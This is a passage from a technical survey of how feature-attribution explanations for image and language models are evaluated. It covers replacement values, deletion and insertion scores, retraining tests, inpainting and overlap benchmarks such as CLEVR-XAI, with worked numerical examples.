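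Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, point out that black is an unsuitable replacement value for images with a black background, where it may change nothing. In images of white handwritten digits on black, for example, a network might tell a 4 from a 9 by the gap at the top of the 4. An explanation that highlights the gap would get no credit, because painting black pixels black leaves the digit as it was.

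Wickstrøm and colleagues compared three methods on handwritten digits with a small network. One of them, KernelSHAP, estimates each feature's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all combinations of the other features being present or absent. The scores below are areas under the deletion curve, so lower is better.

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
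| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |

Changing the replacement value moves layer-wise relevance propagation from last place to first. Both values are common in published work, so a researcher could report either table without raising suspicion.

Wickstrøm and colleagues' main concern is that the replacement value can change which method wins. They searched 18 combinations of replacement value, block size and normalisation for the ones that most favoured a chosen method. On small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Saliency won under every combination they reported, but its lead over KernelSHAP shrank from about 3% to under 1%. These differences aren't all due to the replacement value, because the search also changed the block size.

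Picard and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 14,000 explanations of a ResNet-50's predictions on ImageNet and eleven replacement values:

- single colours: zero, a random colour, and the mean or median colour of the dataset
- noise: uniform or normal
- material from the image itself: its average colour, or its pixels shuffled either locally or across the whole image
- frequency changes: a scrambled magnitude or phase in the image's Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves

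The deletion rankings varied widely with the replacement value. Some of the eleven values look similar, and for a linear model some are equivalent on average, because the model's expected output depends only on the mean of a random replacement. Overwriting with normal noise of mean zero therefore has the same expected effect as overwriting with zero, and uniform noise between 0 and 1 has the same expected effect as mid-grey. But a deep network can react quite differently to noise and to a flat colour with the same mean.

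Insertion rankings were much steadier on the ResNet, but less steady on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Picard and colleagues tested nine replacement values on 6,000 explanations for the transformer. Deletion was as unreliable on the transformer as on the ResNet.

In a linear model, insertion depends on the replacement value exactly as much as deletion does, so it is not inherently safer. Picard and colleagues attribute its steadiness on the ResNet to the strange, mostly empty images that contribute most of the insertion score, because any method that quickly restores something recognisable will score well whatever fills the rest of the image.

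### Symmetric Relevance Gain

It may be possible to make the score neutral even if the replacement value can't be. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) ranked six attribution methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs. Their 40 set-ups combined five kinds of replacement, four sizes of image piece and two differently trained versions of ResNet-50. The replacements ranged from the dataset's mean colour to patches filled in by a diffusion model, which generates plausible image content. Across the set-ups, deletion produced 17 different rankings and insertion produced 23.

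They trace part of the disagreement to how far a method can beat random order on each test. Let $R$ be the average area under the probability curve when the tester removes pieces in random order. The probability can't go below 0, so a method can beat random deletion by at most $R$. It can't go above 1, so a method can beat random insertion by at most $1 - R$. A crude replacement that quickly ruins the image might give $R = 0.1$, which makes these limits 0.1 for deletion and 0.9 for insertion. A gentle one might give $R = 0.6$, which makes them 0.6 and 0.4. In the experiments, the spread between the methods' curves followed this pattern, correlating with $R$ at 0.88 for deletion and −0.92 for insertion.

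Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG) adds the two improvements over random order:

$$\text{SRG} = (\text{Insertion} - R) + (R - \text{Deletion}) = \text{Insertion} - \text{Deletion}$$

Both curves must use the same replacement value. $R$ cancels, so a random order scores 0 and the upper limit is 1 for any replacement value. The 40 set-ups now gave only seven rankings, which differed mostly by swaps of neighbouring methods near the bottom. The scores also varied less across set-ups. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 for deletion and 0.0128 for insertion.

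This deals with the amount of room but not with the reversals in the linear model. In that model, insertion is still a constant minus deletion, so SRG ranks explanations exactly as deletion does. The table gives SRG for the three-feature model. Both curves include the intact and the fully replaced input so that random orders average zero.

| Order | SRG with $r = (0, 0, 0)$ | SRG with $r = (0, 2.5, 2)$ |
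|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | 8 | −1 |
| (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 2 |
| (1, 3, 2) | −2 | 3 |

Blücher and colleagues argue for combining deletion and insertion by citing a proof by Hama and colleagues that both scores have the same best order in additive models. But if that order changes with the replacement value, so does the order that scores best under SRG.

Picard and colleagues tested SRG with ten replacement values and twelve attribution methods on a ResNet-50. The ranking of the methods still changed with the replacement value, and they judged SRG to be as unstable as deletion and insertion. Their explanation is that Blücher and colleagues hadn't tried replacements that remove a lot of information.

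That may be part of it, but one of the replacements in the original study, patches from random training images, also made the network's confidence drop steeply. The two studies also differ in other ways. Picard and colleagues define deletion and insertion with logits, which aren't capped at 1, so the argument about room doesn't apply to their scores. Twelve methods can also swap places in more ways than six methods and a random order can. An experiment that changed only the list of replacement values would settle the question.

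The study by Blücher and colleagues also gives evidence that matching the method's replacement to the metric's still improves scores under SRG. They computed Shapley values with several kinds of replacement and scored each version with four kinds of replacement in the metric. The matching version scored highest in three of the four cases and was only 0.0015 behind in the other. Mismatched versions scored up to 0.07 lower.

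When the metric filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values computed with the same fill method scored 0.47. Those with the worst mismatch scored 0.40, still ahead of layer-wise relevance propagation at 0.35. Blücher and colleagues find this reassuring, and it is for comparing Shapley values with the other methods, but less so for comparing methods with close scores. In the same benchmark, Saliency beat Integrated Gradients by 0.25 to 0.23, a gap smaller than the drop some mismatches caused. Integrated Gradients used its default zero reference input, which may be the only reason it scored lower.

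### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

Another proposal brings in the sizes of the relevances. Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, follow two curves during an insertion test. The model response $\text{MR}_k$ is the class probability after $k$ steps, rescaled to rise from 0 to 1. The density response $\text{DR}_k$ is the share of the map's total relevance that the tester has restored by then:

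$$\text{DR}_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}|R_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|R_i|}$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps and $R_i$ is the relevance of the features restored at step $i$. The insertion version of Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) is the average of $\text{MR}_k - |\text{MR}_k - \text{DR}_k|$. In the deletion version, both curves fall and a lower score is better, so the tester adds the gap between them. An explanation avoids the penalty only if each feature's share of the relevance matches its share of the change in probability. The MAS score therefore changes if someone adds a constant to every relevance, unlike the deletion and insertion scores.

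Walker and colleagues also report that MAS is 1.6 times more invariant to the replacement value. They ranked three explanations of each image with the usual replacements (blur for insertion, black for deletion), ranked them again with random noise or the dataset mean, and correlated the two rankings. MAS had the higher correlation in all 24 comparisons.

The size of the gain depends on the dataset. Based on the published correlations, the average gain is about 1.4 times on ImageNet and 2.6 times on RESISC45, a set of remote-sensing scenes. For a ResNet-101 on ImageNet with noise replacement, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.68 for deletion but only from 0.50 to 0.55 for insertion. In the same setup, the plain difference between insertion and deletion, which is close to SRG, reached 0.60, and the MAS version of that difference reached 0.66. So on ImageNet, subtracting one score from the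 other produced a good part of the improvement without a penalty for magnitude.

Another reason for caution is that the density response depends only on the map, so it stays the same whatever the replacement value. Including it in a score will therefore tend to make the score's rankings steadier. A score made only of the density response would not change with the replacement value at all, but it would contain no information about the network.

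The choice of explanations makes this hard to rule out. On the ResNet, Walker and colleagues compared raw gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, which suppresses negative gradients during the backward pass. They chose these methods because their maps look very different, reasonably arguing that no metric could rank near-identical maps consistently. But the maps also differ a lot in noise, and MAS consistently ranked the noisy gradients last and the sharp guided-backpropagation maps first. A metric that consistently scored sharp maps higher would produce much the same ranking, even if it didn't measure faithfulness.

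MAS has the same problem in the linear case. We can compute it for the two-pixel model $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2$ at $x = (0.9, 0.5)$, using the model's logit in place of the probability. Integrated Gradients gives relevances of 0.9 and 1.5 with a black reference input, and 0.4 and 0 with a grey one.

| Reference input of the explanation | Penalty after the first step, black replacement | Penalty after the first step, grey replacement |
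|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.625 |
| Grey | 0.625 | 0 |

Each explanation avoids the penalty when the metric's replacement value matches the explanation's own baseline. This is the matching effect again, and the penalty strengthens it because the metric now tests whether the sizes of the relevances fit its replacement value, as well as testing their order.

### Averaging over several replacement values

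A tester who can't justify any one replacement value might use several and average the scores. In a linear model, this gives the same score as using the mean of those values as the single replacement, because the deletion score depends linearly on $r$.

For the three-feature model, the mean of the two replacement values is (0, 1.25, 1). The orders (2, 1, 3), (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) average 2.75, 2.5 and 4.25, so (1, 2, 3) wins with the lowest average, although it wasn't the best order under either of the two replacement values.

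Averaging can also hide an important feature. The second pixel of the two-pixel model has a weight of 3 and is mid-grey. Painting it black lowers the logit by 1.5, and painting it white raises it by 1.5. The average change is therefore zero, even though the model responds strongly to this pixel.

Wickstrøm and colleagues average ranks instead of scores. Their Mean Resilience Rank orders the methods under every setting in an agreed list and takes each method's average position:

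$$\text{MRR}_m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \frac{\text{rank}_m(a)}{M}$$

Here $A$ is the list of settings, $M$ is the number of methods, and the lowest score gets rank 0, which is best for deletion. Ranks prevent a setting with large scores from dominating the average, but they also discard the margins between methods. In the three-feature model, switching the replacement value reverses the ranking of the three orders, so their mean ranks are identical.

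Over the 18 settings and four image collections, the mean rank was 0.29 for layer-wise relevance propagation, 0.31 for KernelSHAP and 0.41 for Saliency, where lower is better. With three methods, neighbouring ranks are 0.33 apart, and the standard deviations for KernelSHAP and Saliency were about 0.3, so their ranks varied considerably between settings. On ImageNet, Saliency had the best score under the standard setting and under each of the three settings that the search for manipulations selected, but its mean rank over the full list of settings was the worst of the three.

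Someone therefore has to decide which replacement values go on the list. Adding a very dark grey to a list that already contains black counts almost the same test twice. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen list could make manipulation easier, and that mean ranks depend on which other methods are in the comparison. The amount of computation also multiplies with every setting.

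A fixed list of replacement values, published before the results, would still make it harder for researchers to pick whichever value favours their own method. But the separate rankings are more useful than their average. If one method wins under every value on a varied list, the choice among those values doesn't matter for that comparison. If the winner changes, readers can look up the ranking for the value that suits their purpose.

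The purpose of an explanation sometimes suggests a replacement value. A rejected loan applicant might want to know which of her debts counted most against her compared with having no debts, which calls for a value of zero. Or she might want to compare herself with a typical successful applicant, which calls for that group's average. The two comparisons can have different correct answers. Photographs seldom have such a natural comparison. People don't usually ask why a picture shows a Pomeranian rather than a grey rectangle, and the photographs used to train the network may not include any grey rectangles.

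## Unfamiliar inputs and the ways to avoid them

If a deletion test covers a dog's face with a grey rectangle and the "Pomeranian" output falls, the cause may be the loss of the face or the presence of the rectangle. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a removal test can't separate these causes while its inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the network's training data.

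Suppose an image has two pixels, which always have equal values in the training data, and the correct output is their sum. Each of these models gets every training image right:

| Model | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (0, 1) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $2x_1$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $6x_1 - 4x_2$ | 2 | −4 | 6 |

These models fit the training data equally well, so which one we get depends on incidental things such as the random starting weights. When a tester paints pixel 1 black, this creates a kind of image that never occurred in training, and the output falls by 1, 2 or 6, depending on the model.

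Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that a model trained on images like (0, 1) might have given a different output but would be a different model. The fall of 6 is a fact about the third model, but they object to it as an explanation because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and this fall mostly reflects the starting weights. They call such explanations "socially misaligned" and criticize the metrics for the same reason.

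### Measuring lost information and unfamiliarity

Picard and colleagues tried to measure both causes. For lost information, they use the fall in the energy of the logits as the replacement spreads over the image, which they plot as the mean logit. This is a rough measure, because adding the same number to every logit changes the mean but leaves every class probability as it was. For unfamiliarity, they use the distance to the nearest training example in the network's activations:

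$$D(x) = \min_j \lVert a(x) - a(x_j) \rVert$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$, and $x_j$ runs over the training examples.

Among the usual replacement values, those that removed more information also produced more distant images, and none did well on both measures. Picard and colleagues also gave a ResNet-50 images made entirely of replacement material. For several replacement values, the network still confidently named a class, so an image that looks empty to a person may still affect the network's prediction.

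Insertion starts from such images. Picard and colleagues report that about 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score comes from fairly familiar ones. They chose 80% as a cut-off, marked the steps over which each curve accumulates that share of its area, and looked at the distances at those steps. They don't state how distant an image must be to count as out-of-distribution.

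The steps that contribute most of the area don't necessarily determine the ranking. Suppose the deletion outputs are 1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 for one explanation and 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 for another. The first two steps contribute 86% of the total for the first explanation and 73% for the second, but the scores differ only because of the third step. Deletion rankings could therefore depend on unfamiliar images even if most of the area comes from familiar ones.

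A large distance doesn't show that an output is meaningless, either. Every photograph in ImageNet shows something, so an image with no evidence for any class ought to be far from most of them. So some of the trade-off between removing information and keeping the image familiar may be unavoidable.

A small distance doesn't prove that an input is familiar. In the two-pixel example, if each model's output is its only activation, the model $2x_1$ has an activation of 0 for (0, 1). It has the same activation for an all-black training image, so the distance is zero even though no training image looked like (0, 1). The model $6x_1 - 4x_2$ has an activation of −4, which is 4 away from the nearest training activation. The measure detects that this output is unusual, but the model does compute −4 for this image.

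Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, go further and discount the outputs on unfamiliar images. They train a separate network to compute an inlier score $s$, scaled so that the original photograph gets 1 and a fully grey image gets 0. Their Deletion⁺ score multiplies the classifier's output by it:

$$\text{Deletion}^+ = \int_0^1 p(x_\theta)\, s(x_\theta)\, d\theta$$

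Here $x_\theta$ is the image with a share $\theta$ of its pixels removed, and $p$ is the class probability. The test uses the original classifier, but the score also depends on the second network.

Because lower scores are better, an explanation can score well by quickly making the image look unfamiliar, even if the classifier stays confident. For example, a probability of 0.9 on an image with an inlier score of 0.2 gives 0.18, as if the classifier had lost most of its confidence on a familiar image.

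Qiu and colleagues also built RISE⁺, a version of RISE that uses the same inlier scores to compute its maps. They compared the two using a ResNet-50 on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs in 20 classes. RISE did better on ordinary deletion, scoring 0.187 against 0.212 for RISE⁺ (lower is better), but worse on Deletion⁺, scoring 0.120 against 0.083. This could mean that the correction works, or it could be another case of a method doing well because it uses a component of the metric.

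### Retraining on altered images

Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which avoids unfamiliar inputs by retraining on the altered images. The tester computes an explanation for every image, sets the most relevant pixels (a fixed share of each image) to a constant value, trains a new network on the results and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls a lot, the pixels that the explanation ranked highest contained information that the rest of the image couldn't supply.

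In a test on artificial data, accuracy after retraining held steady until the removals reached the informative features, at 75% removal. This is the intended behaviour, but retraining takes a lot of computing. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each level of removal. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three repeats, or 120 trainings in all. The study used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, because that many trainings on ImageNet were not feasible.

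ROAR tests retrained networks, while the explanations describe the original one. *GANMEX* (2020), which introduces a way to generate reference inputs, therefore describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features. In the two-pixel example, if the original model was $2x_1$, an explanation that ranks pixel 1 first is exactly right. But its ROAR score doesn't reflect this, because a network retrained without pixel 1 learns to double pixel 2 and loses no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every feature in a redundant set has been removed.

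Photographs contain a lot of redundancy. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), the accuracy for Integrated Gradients and two other methods didn't drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. The pruning study took the poor ROAR result of Integrated Gradients to mean that it doesn't highlight the features that contribute most. ROAR supports only the weaker conclusion that a new network doesn't need the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranks highest, because the original network may still have used them.

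Blurring a map can also improve its score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed maps in ways that used neither the model nor the data. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that this can't add information about the model, but the processing often improved the ROAR score. They found that blurrier maps tended to score better on three image collections. The *Fine-Grained* study had already reported that smoothing its own method's maps made their ROAR results match Grad-CAM's.

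A relevance map can score better after blurring, probably because neighboring pixels are redundant. When pixels are removed in the order of a blurred map, whole patches disappear, and the surrounding pixels can't make up for these as easily as for scattered pixels. Smoothing might also correct a noisy ranking, so the better score may be deserved. But blurring can't add information about the model to the map.

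### How the shape of a mask can reveal the class

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from where the image is covered. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so the tester covers it. The retrained network can then infer the object's side from the position of the covered patch. Its accuracy stays high, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

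They express this using mutual information, $I$, which is how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask (the set of covered pixels) and $x'$ for the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The terms on the right are the class information in the remaining pixels once we know the mask, the class information in the mask, and the part of the mask's information that the altered image doesn't reveal.

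In the left-or-right example, the class carries one bit of information if both sides are equally likely. Suppose the pixels that remain after the tester covers the object reveal nothing further about the class, so the first term is 0. The mask reveals the class completely, so the second term is 1. If the patch is visible, the image reveals the whole mask, so the last term is 0 and the total is one bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the patch is undetectable, the last term is 1 and the total is 0, which is the correct result when the explanation is right about where the object is.

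Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on real CIFAR-10 masks, without any pixel values, to test how much class information the masks contain. Its accuracy reached almost 80% with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images. They also trained a small network to detect which pixels had been replaced with a constant colour, and it made almost no mistakes. The retrained network in a ROAR test could therefore get most of its accuracy from the masks.

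The method with the 80% masks was Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image. Among four variants of Integrated Gradients, it scored worst when removal started with the most relevant pixels and best when removal started with the least relevant. Leakage would explain both results, because it keeps accuracy high in either order, and high accuracy counts against a method in the first test but in its favour in the second.

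### Filling holes from neighbouring pixels

Rong and colleagues make the holes harder to see by estimating each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If the direct neighbours sum to 2.1 and the diagonal ones to 1.8, the missing pixel gets 2.1/6 + 1.8/12 = 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5. If some neighbours are missing too, the equations depend on each other and have to be solved together. Adding a little random noise then stops a network from recognising filled pixels by their exact averages. This method is called noisy linear imputation. RemOve And Debias (ROAD) uses it to test the original network without retraining.

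Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 with and without retraining to check whether skipping it changes the results. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first vs least relevant first, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first vs least relevant first, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
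| Retrained vs not retrained, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained vs not retrained, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the new filling, retraining hardly changes the ranking, so the tester can usually skip it. Without retraining, scoring one method took 33 seconds instead of about 65 minutes. Rong and colleagues also trained over 1,000 models on Food-101, a large collection of high-resolution food photographs, and report that the results support those from CIFAR-10.

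The two versions of the test can agree on wrong rankings if they share a bias. Song and colleagues found the advantage for blurry masks in ROAD as well. The filling also restores information. In the two-pixel example, it gives pixel 1 the value of pixel 2, apart from the noise. The image stays familiar and the output of $2x_1$ hardly changes, so the correct explanation again gets no credit. The filling is hard to detect because neighbouring pixels are correlated, and for the same reason it removes little of the information they carry.

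### Inpainting

A generative inpainting model can fill much larger holes with convincing content. The test still runs the original network, but the score also depends on the inpainting model. Qiu and colleagues point out that a picture can look realistic to people and still be out-of-distribution for the network.

Picard and colleagues describe a worse problem. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful explanation ranks the snow first, so the tester removes it, and the inpainting model paints snow back in. The output barely changes, so the faithful explanation gets a bad score. If another explanation ranks the dog first, the inpainting model replaces the dog with more snow.

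They also show that two very different masks, one of scattered random pixels and one with a clear structure, can produce nearly the same reconstructed image. The two explanations would get similar deletion scores because the inpainting model recovers the content either way.

An inpainting model is less likely to regenerate the removed evidence if its training data contained no such evidence. Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, trained a diffusion model only on normal lymph-node tissue and used it to replace the regions that an explanation marked as important for detecting a tumour. They tested seven attribution methods on 100 tumour images, replacing four regions in turn from most to least important, and measured the area under the tumour-probability curve.

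They measured realism with LPIPS, which uses features from a neural network to measure how different two images look. The difference from the original image was 0.22 with their inpainting, 0.39 with blurring, and 0.45 with either the dataset mean or noisy linear imputation. But a replacement that changed nothing would score a perfect 0, so LPIPS doesn't directly measure whether an image is out-of-distribution.

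The tumour probability also fell less with inpainting. For Full-Grad, the best-scoring attribution method, the area was 0.53 with inpainting and 0.37 with the dataset mean. The network may have been reacting to the unnatural colour of the dataset mean, or the inpainting may have left some evidence of the tumour behind. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, although inpainting was meant to solve that problem.

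Afshar and colleagues judged each replacement by how closely its ranking of the seven methods matched the methods' ranking by overlap with annotated tumour regions. Inpainting matched the overlap ranking for five methods, compared with three for the best alternative. However, all six replacements gave the same best and worst methods. Their rankings differed only in the order of the other five, whose overlaps ranged from 0.644 to 0.648, so the order by overlap could easily change with another sample. Overlap also measures agreement with the annotators rather than faithfulness.

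The approach depends on knowing what an image would show if a feature were absent. A tumour would be replaced by normal tissue, whose appearance can be learned from images without tumours. There is no equivalent set of photographs for learning what should replace an arbitrary part of a husky picture, especially when we don't yet know whether the network uses the dog or the snow.

### An image optimised to be empty

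Picard and colleagues' own proposal is to ask the network what an empty image looks like. They search for an image that brings the activations of the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits, as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\lVert a\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $a$ gives the activations of that layer, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ builds an image from waves. The search adjusts only the phases of the waves, $\varphi$. Their strengths, $r$, stay fixed at the dataset's average to keep the image fairly natural. The tester then replaces the removed pixels with pixels from the finished image. This method tests the original network and needs no generative model.

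By their measures, the optimised image gives a better trade-off than the usual replacement values. Part of this result follows from how the image is constructed. If the activations are all zero, the distance to the nearest training example is the length of the shortest activation vector in the training set, however odd the image looks. The logits then equal the last layer's biases, so the measure of lost information is also largely fixed in advance.

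The pattern is also optimised to be neutral only when it fills the whole image. Most steps of a deletion test use a mixture, such as half a dog and half the pattern, and the optimisation doesn't ensure that the pattern is neutral there. Picard and colleagues don't show that the resulting rankings are more accurate.

The images for nine ImageNet models looked very different from one another, which supports the idea that emptiness depends on the model. A comparison of explanations across models would therefore use a different replacement value for each. Picard and colleagues also acknowledge that the search may stop before it finds the best image.

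### Training the model to accept missing inputs

If the model is trained on inputs with parts removed, the tester doesn't have to make those inputs look ordinary. Hase and colleagues proposed this kind of retraining, mainly for language, and *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining (XCR)* (2022) extended the idea to images. As in ROAR, the test is run on a retrained model, but people can go on to use this one, so its explanations describe the system they have.

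Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build masking into the original training. Their language model, Steerling-8B, is trained to restore text in which a marker replaces a random share of the tokens, from none to all. To measure a token's relevance, they replace it with the same marker and record how far the logit falls.

They also make this a condition of faithfulness. An explanation must predict the effect of an intervention to within a chosen tolerance ("agreement"), and the intervention must belong to a family that the model's training supported ("validity"). With black replacement, Gradient×Input exactly predicts the fall of 6 in the output of the model $6x_1 - 4x_2$. The explanation satisfies agreement but not validity, because the training data contained nothing like (0, 1).

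Whether that should count against the explanation depends on what we want to know. If we want to know what the model learned from its data, validity is a sensible requirement. If the model will run on a camera that sometimes gets mud on its lens, the model's response to a dark patch matters even though the training data had none.

Relevance scores may not match the effect of hiding tokens, even when the model is familiar with the mask marker. In the film review "dull, tedious and hardly exciting", hiding "dull" or "tedious" alone may barely change the output, while hiding both may change it a lot. Adding up the two small relevances would then underestimate the combined effect. Random masking also can't cover every case thoroughly, because a 20-token sentence has about a million possible masks, and a deletion test uses the unusual ones that hide all the most relevant tokens.

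Training with masking also changes what the model relies on. In the two-pixel example, a model that often sees one pixel hidden learns to double the other, so hiding pixel 1 doesn't lower its output. That result is correct for the masked model, but it wouldn't tell us whether an ordinary model had learned $x_1 + x_2$ or $2x_1$. Nor would it tell us what most existing language models rely on, since they learned to predict the next token from intact text. Madsen and colleagues say their recipe can also apply to fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model, but with weaker guarantees than masking from the start.

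## Scoring relevance against marked concepts, objects and parts

The tests described so far alter the input, and some also retrain the network. Comparing a relevance map with a region that someone has marked, such as the outline of a dog, avoids both. The network runs on the original image, so the tester doesn't have to choose a replacement value or worry that the altered input is unfamiliar to the network.

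### Three ways to score the overlap

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, which uses only the most relevant pixel of each map. The map scores a hit if that pixel lies inside the marked object and a miss otherwise. An attribution method's score is its share of hits over many images.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, use more of the map. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the relevance that falls inside the marked region $M$. For relevance rank accuracy, the tester counts the pixels in $M$, takes the same number of top-ranked pixels from the map, and computes the share of these that lie inside $M$:

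$$\text{Mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} R_i}{\sum_{i} R_i}, \qquad \text{Rank} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_{|M|} \cap M\,|}{|M|}$$

Both need a map without negative values. Here is a map of nine pixels, with the marked region in bold:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 6 \\ 0 & \mathbf{5} & \mathbf{4} \\ 0 & \mathbf{3} & \mathbf{1} \end{pmatrix}$$

The highest value, 6, lies outside the region, so the pointing game records a miss. The region holds 13 of the 20 units of relevance, which gives a mass accuracy of 0.65. Three of the four highest values are inside, so the rank accuracy is 0.75.

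Mass accuracy also depends on how the tester prepares the map. Attribution methods usually give a pixel three relevances, one for each colour channel. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them into one positive number, some of which involve squaring. Squaring every value in the example lowers the mass accuracy to 0.58 but doesn't change the rank accuracy.

A map with equal relevance everywhere would get a mass accuracy of 4/9, or 0.44, because the region covers four of the nine pixels. The score of 0.65 is only about 0.2 above this baseline, and the same score would exceed the baseline by more if the region were smaller. Position also matters, because objects in photographs are often near the middle. Arras and colleagues note that always pointing at the centre of the image already does well in the pointing game.

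### The network has to use the marked region

These scores measure faithfulness only if the network relies almost entirely on the marked concept. Suppose a classifier computes the logit for "cow" as $f = c + 9g$, where $c$ is the amount of cow in the image and $g$ is the amount of grass, and both equal 1. A faithful map puts a tenth of its relevance on the cow. If the cow is the marked region, this map has a mass accuracy of 0.1 and fails the pointing game. A map that puts all its relevance on the cow gets a perfect score on both, although it is wrong about the classifier.

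Zhang and colleagues have a real case of this in their own paper. They trained a network to tag photographs from the web, and its map for the tag "father" concentrated on the child. They took this as a sign of what the network had learned about fathers, which seems reasonable. If someone had outlined the father, the pointing game would have counted the same map as a miss. (Their main aim was to locate objects, and for that purpose it would be a miss.)

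Because trained networks pick up such cues, several groups have built images or networks for which they know in advance where the relevance should go.

### Questions about rendered objects

Arras and colleagues built their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, from computer-generated scenes of three to ten geometric objects on a grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the renderer supplies the exact outline of the target, in this case the sphere. Another question about the same scene has a different target, so a method can't do well by highlighting every object. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions with one target each. The network answered 98.2% of them correctly, and the table gives results for those.

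| Method | Mass accuracy, target object | Rank accuracy, target object | Mass accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

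The table shows the scores of each method's best variant, which Arras and colleagues selected on the same benchmark. The choice of variant mattered a lot for Integrated Gradients, whose mass and rank accuracy were both only 0.27 with a black reference input. The version in the table uses the average colour of the training images as its reference.

Part of that improvement may come from the reference input rather than the network. The average colour of these scenes is close to the grey of the surface, so the background hardly differs from the reference input and gets almost no relevance, whatever the network computes. This probably explains much of the 0.97 in the last column. Arras and colleagues expect a similar effect for Gradient×Input if the pixel values were shifted so that their average was zero.

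Grad-CAM's low scores are probably also due to its coarse maps, where even a correctly placed spot spills over the edges of a small object. On targets of more than 1,000 pixels, its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55, the same as the gradient's, but its mass accuracy was still the lowest at 0.29.

To check that the network uses the target object, Arras and colleagues scored questions about colour separately, because an object's colour is visible only on the object. The scores were close to those for all simple questions. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, scored 0.87 on colour questions and 0.85 on all simple questions. They concluded that the network also focuses on the target for the other questions.

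The check is sensible, but it relies on the attribution methods under test to show what the network does, and it doesn't show that the network uses nothing else. To find the tiny cyan sphere, the network may have to rule out the other spheres, and relevance on those would then be correct. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the network could recognise shapes partly from shadows, which the masks leave out. They also found that mass accuracy for layer-wise relevance propagation rose to 0.90 when the network's confidence in its answer was near 100%, and suggest that at lower confidence the network may spread its relevance over several objects. A score below 1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the attribution method is wrong.

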